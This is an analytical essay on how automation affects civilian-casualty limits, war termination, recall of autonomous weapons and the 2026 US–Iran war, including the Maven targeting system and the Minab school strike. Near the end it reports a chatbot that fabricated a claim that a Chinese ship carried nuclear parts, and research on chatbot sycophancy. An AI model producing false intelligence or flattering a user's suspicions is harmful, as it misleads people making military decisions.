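The casualty limit looks more like a real choice. Israel had set lower limits in earlier wars in Gaza, when its officers were often not allowed to endanger any civilians, sometimes allowed to endanger up to five, and only rarely 10 or more. The higher limit affected what its forces did. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. Israel could also revise the limit. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all such strikes that endangered civilians.

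It is much less clear what the leaders understood, because the limit applied to an estimate of how many people were present. Israeli officers routinely assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged from phone signals. On 16 November Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying its target was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If phone use had suggested that a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents remained, the method would have predicted four people in the house, and even a limit of five would have allowed the strike. According to two survivors, 52 relatives were sheltering inside and at least 42 died.

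An outdated record can make a limit ineffective in the same way, as apparently happened at the Minab school in Iran in 2026. The Israeli military rarely counted the civilians it had killed, so its officers had little chance to discover that the method was failing. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks that AI tools assist or perform in the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform. It warns that if forces automate proportionality assessments, the senior people who accept the risk have to know how accurate those assessments are. Ministers need to know this too, because if the estimates are often ten times too low, a strike approved under a limit of five civilian deaths could kill fifty.

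+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* suggests that the limit on deaths per strike did little to restrict the total. Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story, imagines 40,000 suspected militants, each with a house, and 20 permitted deaths per house. The limit would then have allowed 800,000 deaths, more than a third of Gaza's population, though Israel killed far fewer people.

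### Costs that leaders no longer feel

All these rules concern civilians on the other side. Leaders often feel the deaths of their own soldiers more sharply, and machines can prevent many of those deaths. Hoffman worries that voters who lose no sons or daughters have less reason to demand peace. This assumes that casualties reduce public support for a war and that leaders need that support.

The evidence for the first is fairly good. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. At that rate, machines that halved a country's casualties would preserve only 4 or 5 points of support, while machines that cut them from 10,000 to 100 would preserve 30. But casualties rose as the wars went on, so part of the decline may have been weariness. In a survey experiment,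 Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve conscription, which suggests that people also respond to a burden that might fall on them.

Public support for a war depends on more than casualties. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler surveyed Americans during the Iraq War and found that people tolerated losses much more readily if they expected the United States to succeed. A war can also be unpopular without losses. In Gallup's polls, 47 percent of Americans approved of the air campaign in Libya in March 2011, and 39 percent in June, although no American had died in combat there.

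Libya is more relevant to the second assumption. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The Obama administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because the operation involved no ground troops and no American casualties. The House of Representatives refused either to authorise the campaign or to cut off its funds, and the campaign continued. The war was not popular, but the absence of casualties made the opposition easier to ignore. This happened even though most of the aircraft had crews, so automation would extend an existing pattern. It could also give leaders less reason to settle.

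A government can impose restraint even when its own soldiers are not at risk. American crews flying drones over Pakistan and Yemen faced almost no danger, yet President Obama required near-certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. PBS reports that the number of strikes then dropped steeply, though strikes in Pakistan had been declining since 2010, so the rule does not fully explain the drop. The United States applied a looser standard in Iraq and Syria, which shows that the restraint depended on what leaders wanted from each war.

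Money and ammunition also limit a war. One of +972 Magazine's sources said Israel stopped its mass bombing of junior militants after a week or two, mainly to save bombs in case it had to fight Hezbollah. Kingsley reports that starting in November 2023, amid a global outcry, Israel saved ammunition and tightened some of its rules. Other sources mention American pressure. If ammunition mattered as much as that source thought, an army with plenty of cheap drones would have had less reason to stop.

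## Deciding when to stop, and making forces stop

A shortage of bombs can slow a war, but a government still has to decide when to end it. Clausewitz argued that once the effort exceeds the value of the political purpose, the government must give up the purpose and make peace. To follow this rule, a government needs two separate abilities. It must be able to choose its termination conditions and to make its forces obey an order to halt. State A's cabinet might know what it would settle for but have no way to reach a drone that took off an hour ago, or it might have perfectly obedient drones but never agree on terms.

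### Prussia in 1866 and the United States in 1950

Prussia beat Austria's main army at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, which left the road to Vienna open. King Wilhelm I wanted to march on and take Austrian land, and many of his officers agreed. Otto von Bismarck, his chief minister, wanted to stop. He had wanted Austria out of German affairs, and Austria was now ready to leave. A longer war might bring in France, and a humiliated Austria would want revenge. Bismarck won the king over with the crown prince's help, and the two sides signed preliminary terms on 26 July. Austria lost none of its own territory to Prussia, and it stayed neutral four years later when Prussia fought France. Much of the story comes from Bismarck's memoirs, which probably exaggerate the generals' opposition, but Prussia's government did halt a winning army because it already had what it wanted.

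The Korean War went differently. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations called on it to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two states. In an August State Department draft, *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950), the military objective was still to "repel the armed attack" and restore peace in the area. On 15 September American marines landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and within two weeks the North Korean army was in flight. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, to destroy that army and authorised him to cross the parallel to do it.

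The dates don't quite support the idea that success enlarged the aim in Korea. According to Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a copy of the US Army's official history, President Truman approved a policy allowing operations north of the 38th parallel on 11 September, four days before the Inchon landing. The draft policy, Lay (1950), *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, noted that the United Nations had wanted a united Korea since 1947, so the wider aim predated the victory. Under the draft, UN forces could pursue the North Korean army across the parallel only if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered the North or announced that they would. Occupying the North would need Truman's explicit approval and the support of UN members.

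Success weakened these conditions. On 27 September the Army's chief of operations, General Bolte, called permission to cross "a matter of military urgency" because the troops were nearing the parallel so quickly. He feared that a pause would let the North Koreans escape. George Marshall, the new Secretary of Defense, then told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. The Joint Chiefs had told MacArthur to use only Korean ground troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders, but MacArthur dropped that limit on 24 October, as Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory* recounts. When the Joint Chiefs asked why, he cited military necessity and Marshall's message, and they let his order stand.

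Four days earlier, MacArthur's own headquarters had circulated a report, which it called reliable, that 400,000 Chinese soldiers were waiting at the border crossings. Yet Korean War Online quotes an assessment of 28 October that the best time for China to intervene had "long since passed". Chinese troops had already begun fighting, and in November they drove the UN forces back. In 1951 Washington was willing to accept an armistice and a South Korea whose northern boundary lay no further south than the parallel, according to a directive from that year in the State Department's published records. These terms were close to the situation before the invasion.

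Truman kept some control over the purpose of the war, since he chose a wider aim and later gave it up. But for several weeks he had to make decisions at the pace of the advance, and MacArthur loosened one of his limits without asking. Faster forces would leave even less time to decide. Software could also help a government enforce its limits, because a drone programmed with a boundary stays inside it until someone changes the setting. If MacArthur's forces had been restricted this way, and only Washington could change the setting, he would have had to ask first.

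### Why two governments may find no terms

Bismarck could stop because Austria accepted his terms. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to agree. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a division of the prize that both prefer to a war. Fearon imagines two people who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. The fight is worth $30 on average to each person (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

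In the war over the province, let p be A's percentage chance of winning, and let the whole prize be worth 100. If the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, A will accept any share above p − a, and B will concede any share below p + b. The bargaining range lies between these two figures.

The range can disappear if the governments disagree about p. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75 percent and B puts A's chance at 55. The table shows what each will agree to at different costs:

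| Cost of war | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to each side | 60 | 70 | Anything from 60 to 70 for A |
| 5 to each side | 70 | 60 | None |
| 5 to A, 15 to B | 70 | 70 | Exactly 70 for A |

The two estimates of A's chance of winning are 20 points apart. A settlement is possible only if the two sides' costs add up to at least 20, so none remains when automation cuts the total from 30 to 10. If both governments put A's chance at 65, however, costs of 5 each would still leave a range of settlements from 60 to 70. Lower costs therefore hinder settlement by making disagreements about A's chance harder to bridge.

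Automation may not reduce the losses from war by much. Machines can keep soldiers out of danger, but they don't protect towns or power stations, and B may lose more of both if A can strike faster. Fearon also measures losses against the value of the prize, so even if automation leaves them unchanged, they will count for less to a government that starts to want the province more.

Fearon argues that the two governments may keep different estimates even though they could share information, because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and each has reason to mislead the other to get a better deal. He gives the example of the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's more accurate estimate rested on good intelligence and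 on reforms to its army that few foreigners understood. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced that its army was good, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

If one government wants to convince another that its drones can get through the other's jamming, the most convincing proof is a demonstration, but the other side's engineers will then start work on a countermeasure. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts that the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities will cause information failures in a conflict between people and AI systems. Two governments would face the same difficulty, and each may be unsure even of what its own software can do.

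Fighting can give states information that talks don't. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength and end when combat corrects their estimates. Suppose A's first offensive fails and A lowers its estimate from 75 to 62. If each side would lose 5 by fighting on, A will demand at least 57. B will still concede 60, so they can settle.

This account explains short wars better than long ones. In a review of two books on how wars end, the political scientist Slantchev notes that most wars last less than six months. But the front in Korea settled into stalemate in 1951, and the two sides fought for two more years. For the last 15 months, the only issue holding up a ceasefire was whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. Elizabeth Stanley, who wrote one of the books, blames domestic politics. Truman had publicly committed to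 voluntary return without thinking through how the Communist side would react, and Stalin was benefiting from the war. Slantchev finds gaps in her explanation too, and suggests that Eisenhower's threat to escalate may have mattered more. In both explanations, the war continued for reasons other than a lack of facts about the front.

Leaders may also fight on to save themselves. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some leaders expect prison, exile or death after even a moderate defeat, and so have little to lose by fighting on in the hope of victory. Suppose B's president will survive only if B keeps at least half the province. A settlement that leaves B with 40 percent of it is then no better for him than losing everything, while he thinks he has a 45 percent chance of winning if he fights on. He will refuse the settlement even if B would gain from it. More accurate forecasts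 would not change his mind, because he already knows the odds. Terms may also fail because a government's aims change while it negotiates, as may have happened with the failed settlements of the 2026 war with Iran.

### Why a truce may be hard to trust

Even two governments that agree about the odds may be unable to stop fighting. Each may fear that the other will use a truce to get stronger and then break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because neither side can bind itself to keep the deal.

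Suppose both governments put A's chance of winning at 65 percent, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 5 percent of what is in dispute by fighting on. Any settlement giving A between 60 and 70 percent would then suit them both today. But it would also give B the year without fighting that it needs to retrain its drones, after which A's chance would be only 40 percent. B could then threaten a new war and would concede at most 45 percent. B can promise now not to do this, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

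If A's cabinet looks ten years ahead, even a very generous offer will not tempt it. Were B to hand over the entire province for the first year, A would average

$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 45 = 50.5$$

Fighting on is worth 60 to A if a victory settles the matter for good. A therefore fights on, although both sides know the odds and would prefer a lasting peace. If retraining took five years, B could solve the problem by giving A 75 for those five years and 45 afterwards. A would average 60 and B 40, which is more than the 30 B could expect from fighting. The size and speed of the change therefore both matter, in line with Powell (2006), who finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem.

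A truce can also fail because striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A would win 75 percent of the time if it broke the truce and 55 percent of the time if B did, with each side again losing 5 by fighting. A would rather attack than accept less than 70, and B would rather attack than concede more than 60. These are the same figures as in the dispute over estimates, but here the governments agree on the odds. Fearon doubts that an advantage this extreme has often caused wars by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. A swarm of stored drones that could destroy an army in one morning would narrow that range.

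A state that doesn't trust its enemy to keep a peace can try to leave the enemy unable to break it. Reiter (2010), in *How Wars End*, asks why Truman set out to conquer North Korea before the war had turned in his favour. Reiter's general answer is that a victor who annexes an enemy, occupies it or changes its regime no longer has to trust it. On this view, distrust can lead a state to expand its war aims even without success on the battlefield, which would fit the timing of Truman's decision. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, gives the example of the Allies, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 in large part because they didn't believe any deal with Hitler would hold.

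Slantchev reports that, by Reiter's count, only about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or an imposed change of regime. Reiter thinks governments settle for less than this if they lose hope of winning, expect costs to rise sharply, capture ground that makes the enemy less dangerous, or find a third party to guarantee the peace. Slantchev objects that states could have foreseen the costs, or found a guarantor, without fighting first. The objection is fair if Reiter's list is meant to explain why wars happen, but the list is still useful to a government that wants to end one.

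Software could make commitment problems worse because an upgrade is hard to see. If B adds two armoured divisions during a truce, A's satellites will probably find them, but drones that B has retrained look the same as before. Peace Magazine's *AI and War* (2024), an opinion article, argues that no state would let an opponent's inspectors examine its military software, for fear that they would copy it. An inspection could also take years, and the software would have changed by the end.

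The argument is persuasive about code, but a truce can limit where weapons are placed instead. A and B could agree to pull their launchers 50 kilometres back from the river, and each could check this from above. A better-trained drone that can't reach the front is less of a threat. New software also has to be tested against real jamming and real defences, and the test flights may be visible. The claim that invisible upgrades will prevent truces is conjecture, because no public evidence yet shows how far an upgrade made during a truce can shift the odds between two armies. In the example, a fall from 65 percent to 60 would not have kept A fighting. If both sides upgrade at about the same pace, the odds may not shift at all.

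The other remedy is to make restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state, A, about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and a rival, B, that doesn't know whether A would use it to take away B's sovereignty. If B is afraid enough, it may attack while it still can. Suppose B would keep 40 under a restrained A and nothing under an unrestrained one, and that fighting now is worth 30 to B. B will wait only if it thinks the chance that A is restrained is above 75 percent. Even a government that sincerely means to stop may have to prove it. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, also treats the commitment problem as the more serious of Fearon's two mechanisms in a race to build superintelligence. Both works are about starting a war, but an army deciding whether to accept a truce has the same reason to worry.

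### Whether better prediction would bring the sides together

If a war continues because two governments disagree about the odds, better prediction might help end it by bringing their estimates together. Suppose A's software lowers A's estimate of its own chances from 75 to 68, and B's software raises B's estimate of A's chances from 55 to 62. If further fighting would cause each side losses worth 5, A now demands at least 63 and B will concede up to 67. A settlement is possible again, even though the expected losses have not changed.

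How likely this is depends on why the estimates differed. Fearon gives three reasons: emotion can bias leaders, analysts can reach different conclusions about a complicated world, and each side may know things the other does not. Good software might reduce the first two, since a model should not overrate A's army unless its makers or users lead it to. It can do less about the third, because A's model will include data on A's new missiles and B's model will not. Each model may become more accurate about its own side's strengths and stay wrong about the enemy's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues more generally that such bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not remove them by default.

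Software might help the two sides communicate. *TASRA* (2023) calls it conceivable, though "a long shot", that AI could reduce states' incentives for war, and proposes research on AI-assisted negotiation. In one of its exercises, Alice helps another player, Bob, win a video game by sending him messages about its goal. She incurs a penalty for each message she writes herself but not for those a program suggests, and the program has to learn to make useful suggestions. Alice and Bob want the same result, however, so the exercise leaves out the conflicting aims that make peace talks difficult. A program mediating between A and B would have to rely on what each chose to tell it, and both would have reason to lie.

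If A and B each told a trusted mediator the least they would accept, it could still do what neither government can do alone, and tell them whether any settlement would satisfy both without revealing either minimum. A would be tempted to overstate its minimum, which would sometimes hide a possible settlement, but a government that badly wanted to stop might give an honest figure. People have mediated this way for centuries. Software would do it faster and might give both governments some confidence that the mediator was impartial.

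Experience with earlier technologies suggests the opposite. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often gone to war because they expected a new technology to bring a quick victory. Its examples include Germany's railways in 1914 and American precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. The commentary concedes that quick victories do sometimes happen, and a list of famous disappointments can't show how often. But the list gives good reason to expect that an advantage in AI, real or imagined, will first raise a government's estimate of its own chances. A government that asked a language model what terms to accept might face a further problem, because models have often avoided conceding in simulated crises.

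Automated fighting might produce evidence faster. Drones record what they hit, so A could learn within days that its offensive had failed, where an earlier army might have needed months. The Army War College's *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* describes war as revealing each nation's true capabilities and resolve, much as a car's final price reveals what the buyer and dealer would accept. The comparison weakens if capabilities keep changing. If both sides can replace their software every few weeks, A may blame last month's defeat on a fault it has since fixed, and B may expect its next version to do better. Both could then remain optimistic through a long run of bad results.

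### Getting forces to obey

Once A and B have agreed to stop, they still have to tell their forces. This was a problem long before automation. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, and their armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974. He had seen leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War but took them for an enemy trick, and gave up only when his former commander came to cancel his orders.

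Onoda's case is more instructive for automated weapons, because the message reached him and he didn't trust it. A weapon that obeyed any message telling it to stop would be useless, because B would send one. A recall order therefore needs a code that B can't forge. If an attack has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code, A's government may want to stop but have no way to send an order that its weapons will accept.

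Operators can recall some weapons today if the communications link is working. Israel's Harop, a drone that circles for hours and then dives onto its target, lets its operator call off an attack, and so does the smaller American Switchblade. Without a link, the weapon follows whatever rule its makers or users gave it beforehand. If A's weapons are set to break off when they lose contact, B can defend itself by jamming. If they are set to carry on, B's jamming will block A's recall order. The drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets under jamming show that an army at war is inclined to let its weapons carry on. A ceasefire between such forces should probably require both sides to stop jamming before it requires them to stop firing.

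The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 deals with a simpler version of this problem. It bans floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them, and it obliges states to do their utmost to clear their mines once the war is over. A time limit would also suit drones, since one with a 40-minute battery can't break a truce that begins an hour after its launch. Negotiators can allow for such delays, as they did in Korea, where they signed the armistice at ten in the morning on 27 July 1953 and the fighting stopped at ten that night. A delay of hours isn't enough for a weapon that can wait on the seabed for months, so such a weapon needs a built-in time limit or a reliable communications link.

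Individual soldiers may also stop before their government does. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an American navy drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to a drone, and some have followed a drone to Ukrainian lines. In both wars people watched the drones' video and decided what the soldiers' gestures meant.

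It is much less certain that a weapon could decide this alone. Software can probably recognise raised hands in clear daylight. It would be harder to recognise a wounded man who can't raise them, or a group on a thermal camera in which two men have dropped their rifles and a third has not. Software that spares only people who are nearly certain to be surrendering will kill some who are, while software that spares people readily will let B's soldiers fake surrender by putting their hands up until the drone has passed. Killing soldiers who are surrendering could prolong a war, because soldiers who expect to die if they surrender have good reason to keep fighting.

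After a ceasefire begins, each government has to interpret what the other's machines do. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. India said two days later that it had fired the missile by accident because of a technical malfunction, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but it did not shoot back. Two nuclear-armed rivals can therefore have such an accident without starting to fight, though in this case nobody was killed, the countries were not already at war, and Pakistan's leaders had days to think. The first explanation of an accident may also be incomplete, since what India had called a malfunction turned out to be partly human error.

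A truce between automated armies would give each side less evidence for judging the other's intentions. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A means to cheat, and in the first week one of A's drones crosses the river and kills two soldiers. If a cheating A would cause such an incident in half of all weeks, and an honest A would cause one through malfunctions in 5 percent of weeks, B should now put the chance of cheating at about 53 percent. If A's drones malfunction this way in 20 percent of weeks instead, the chance is only about 22 percent. Unreliable machines make each incident less alarming, but they also make it easier for A to cheat and call it a malfunction.

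A could try to prove its innocence by showing B the drone's records. But the records might reveal how the drone finds its targets, and B would suspect that A had altered them. Independent monitors can help, although they often establish only that something exploded. In 2017 monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe logged about 400,000 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine, but such a count doesn't show who ordered each violation, or whether anyone did.

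There is no well-documented case so far of autonomous weapons fighting on after their government ordered them to stop. People who fear this will happen are extrapolating from jamming, accidents and messages that arrived too late. The general whose forces went further than Washington had allowed in Korea in 1950 had received and understood his instructions.

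## The 2026 war with Iran: fast targeting and shifting aims

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the American military has used AI more in this war than in any before it. The war is therefore a fair test of whether political aims governed a fast campaign. It is a weak test of whether competition between automated forces dictates those aims, because Iran had many drones and missiles but no known equivalent of the American targeting software.

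### From the first strikes to December 2026

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, puts the first-day figure for the 1991 air war against Iraq at just over 150. An air strike in the opening hours killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was succeeded by his son Mojtaba.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, published running totals of the targets it had struck. The table uses CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 6 April and earlier editions for the first 13 days and the first 29 days.

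| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The averages are rough because CENTCOM rounded its totals, and the decline was not smooth. Rudaw reported a total of 9,000 on 24 March, which suggests the pace picked up again for a few days. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after one month, but CENTCOM's count reached that figure about a week later.

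President Trump had said the war would last four or five weeks. According to Schmitt's earlier article, Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, Iran rejected an American ceasefire proposal in March, but a fragile ceasefire took hold in April. It did not settle who controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf, or what would happen to Iran's nuclear programme. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding covering both. China Daily's *Truce comes under strain as US, Iran trade strikes* (2026) reported that within two weeks they were trading strikes and accusing each other of breaking it. On 11 July American forces struck Iran over an attack on a civilian ship, and Iran declared the strait closed again, according to the Associated Press's *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026). That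 month Trump declared the ceasefire over, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

Also in July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. O'Connor cites Axios for this, which relied on unnamed sources. The bombing continued in bursts into August. The administration announced the end of Operation Epic Fury, its name for the campaign, but the war went on. In late August the Treasury began a heavier round of sanctions.

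The large exchanges seem to have eased around then, since on 18 November Iran claimed its first strike on an American base in Kuwait in nearly three months. Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) still referred to a "fragile ceasefire" on 30 November, but both sides were using force. Rudaw reported that an Iranian drone had killed two Italians in Kuwait and that American forces had disabled a commercial ship in the Gulf of Oman. On 29 November CENTCOM said it had destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat that was trying to lay mines, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran threatens to inflict “greatest economic crisis of the century”* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026) reports that two days later Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade.

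### What Maven did and what people decided

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, was central to the targeting. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes how Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, provided what Brennan calls an additional reasoning layer within Maven. A third system, Anduril's Lattice, combined sensor data to show commanders what was happening.

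Maven also proposed coordinates for strikes and matched military units to missions. Tech Brew reports that this kind of target identification took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and about 20 people in the war with Iran. Cooper said that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Some of this speed came in tasks other than choosing targets. Brennan cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who said that AI had cut the time needed to warn aircraft crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Earlier warning of an Iranian missile battery makes a pilot safer and takes no decision away from ministers.

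People still made the decisions to attack. Trump started the war, paused it and resumed it. Senior commanders approved the lists of targets, and officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and attacking a target and AI that controls it. On the public evidence, Maven supported the process and was therefore a decision-support system, although nobody has published how long each review took.

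Vision of Humanity reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Cooper's remark about seconds doesn't show that the military reached this goal, though Vision of Humanity treats it as apparent confirmation. Even on the first day, American forces struck a target about once every 86 seconds on average.

The value of this speed depended on the target. According to LatestLY, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged during the fighting. A missile launcher that comes out of a bunker may drive away within minutes, before commanders decide to strike it. Many of the other 9,000 or so targets were probably buildings and other fixed sites that would still have been there a week later. Commanders had a reason to hit these quickly too, because the plan was to strike everywhere at once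 and shock the Iranian leadership. But that deadline came from the American plan, and waiting would not have let a faster Iranian system gain an advantage.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

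The number of dead is in dispute. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack and counted at least 157, including 123 children, while Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives at least 168 as Iran's figure for all the dead, so some of the disagreement may come from reports that confuse the number of children with the total.

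The building was once part of a military compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's regime. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while those from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in one intelligence tool. But the official database that planners used to build the strike list did not include the note, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

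The targeting system flagged some of its Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some targets with flagged records anyway, and two of the three said the reason was "expediency". Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first, and had not reached every fixed site before the war began.

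The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. CENTCOM's civilian protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few of the posts. The Los Angeles Times reports that civilian protection staff never reviewed the site.

It is less clear whether AI contributed. The officials cited by the *Los Angeles Times* include overreliance on AI among the causes. But former military officials and others who knew about the bombing blamed people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). An out-of-date record would also have misled a planner who worked on paper. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people.

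The warnings also make it hard to blame only trust in machines, because commanders who approved flagged records had a reason to doubt them and ignored it to save time. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, gave a more plausible account of what AI might add. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. Software that copies existing methods can spread such errors faster, since at any fixed error rate, more strikes mean more mistakes.

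Washington created most of the time pressure. In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise the targets, officials told the Los Angeles Times. The administration had also cut the civilian protection staff. Both decisions affected how many civilians the war was likely to kill, whether or not the people who made them saw them that way. A government that wanted to avoid such deaths could have started the campaign with fewer targets or kept the staff, since Iran could not force it to do otherwise.

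The government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Leaders who don't learn or admit why a strike went wrong are poorly placed to decide how much civilian harm to accept in the next campaign.

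### A false report about a Chinese ship

Old data caused the mistake at Minab, but in another incident that spring, AI produced the false information itself. CNN first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous sources.

An analyst at the Hawaii-based Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Military aircraft were in the air and teams were preparing to board the ship when officials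 looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had produced its main claim, and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", which seems too strong. The Maritime Executive expects that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but China might have responded only with protests. CENTCOM did not immediately comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

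Commanders kept all their authority. They received a report, ordered preparations and cancelled them, and no software could have boarded the ship without them. But until someone traced the claim to its source, they were deciding what to do about cargo that did not exist. Under the four checks on whether a leader has really made a choice, they had alternatives and their forces obeyed them, but they did not understand the situation. The report's standard format made this harder to notice, because nothing in its appearance showed that its main claim came from a chatbot.

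This looks like automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems when it did not report them. They also followed its wrong advice, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

Language models produce a similar effect. Defense One describes Wharton School research, published in January 2026, in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied what they call "cognitive surrender", the habit of adopting a chatbot's answer without scrutiny. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and about 15 points lower when it was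 wrong.

On those figures, a chatbot improves people's average score as long as it is right more than about 38 percent of the time. That helps to explain why armed forces adopt such tools despite the errors. But an average counts every mistake equally, and the harm from mistaking one ship's cargo for weapons parts could far outweigh the benefit of a hundred correct cargo reports.

Defense One also describes a February 2026 Princeton paper, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and isolates them in their existing beliefs. An analyst who suspected a ship might therefore get an answer that confirmed the suspicion. Nobody has published the question the analyst asked in this case, so we don't know whether that happened.

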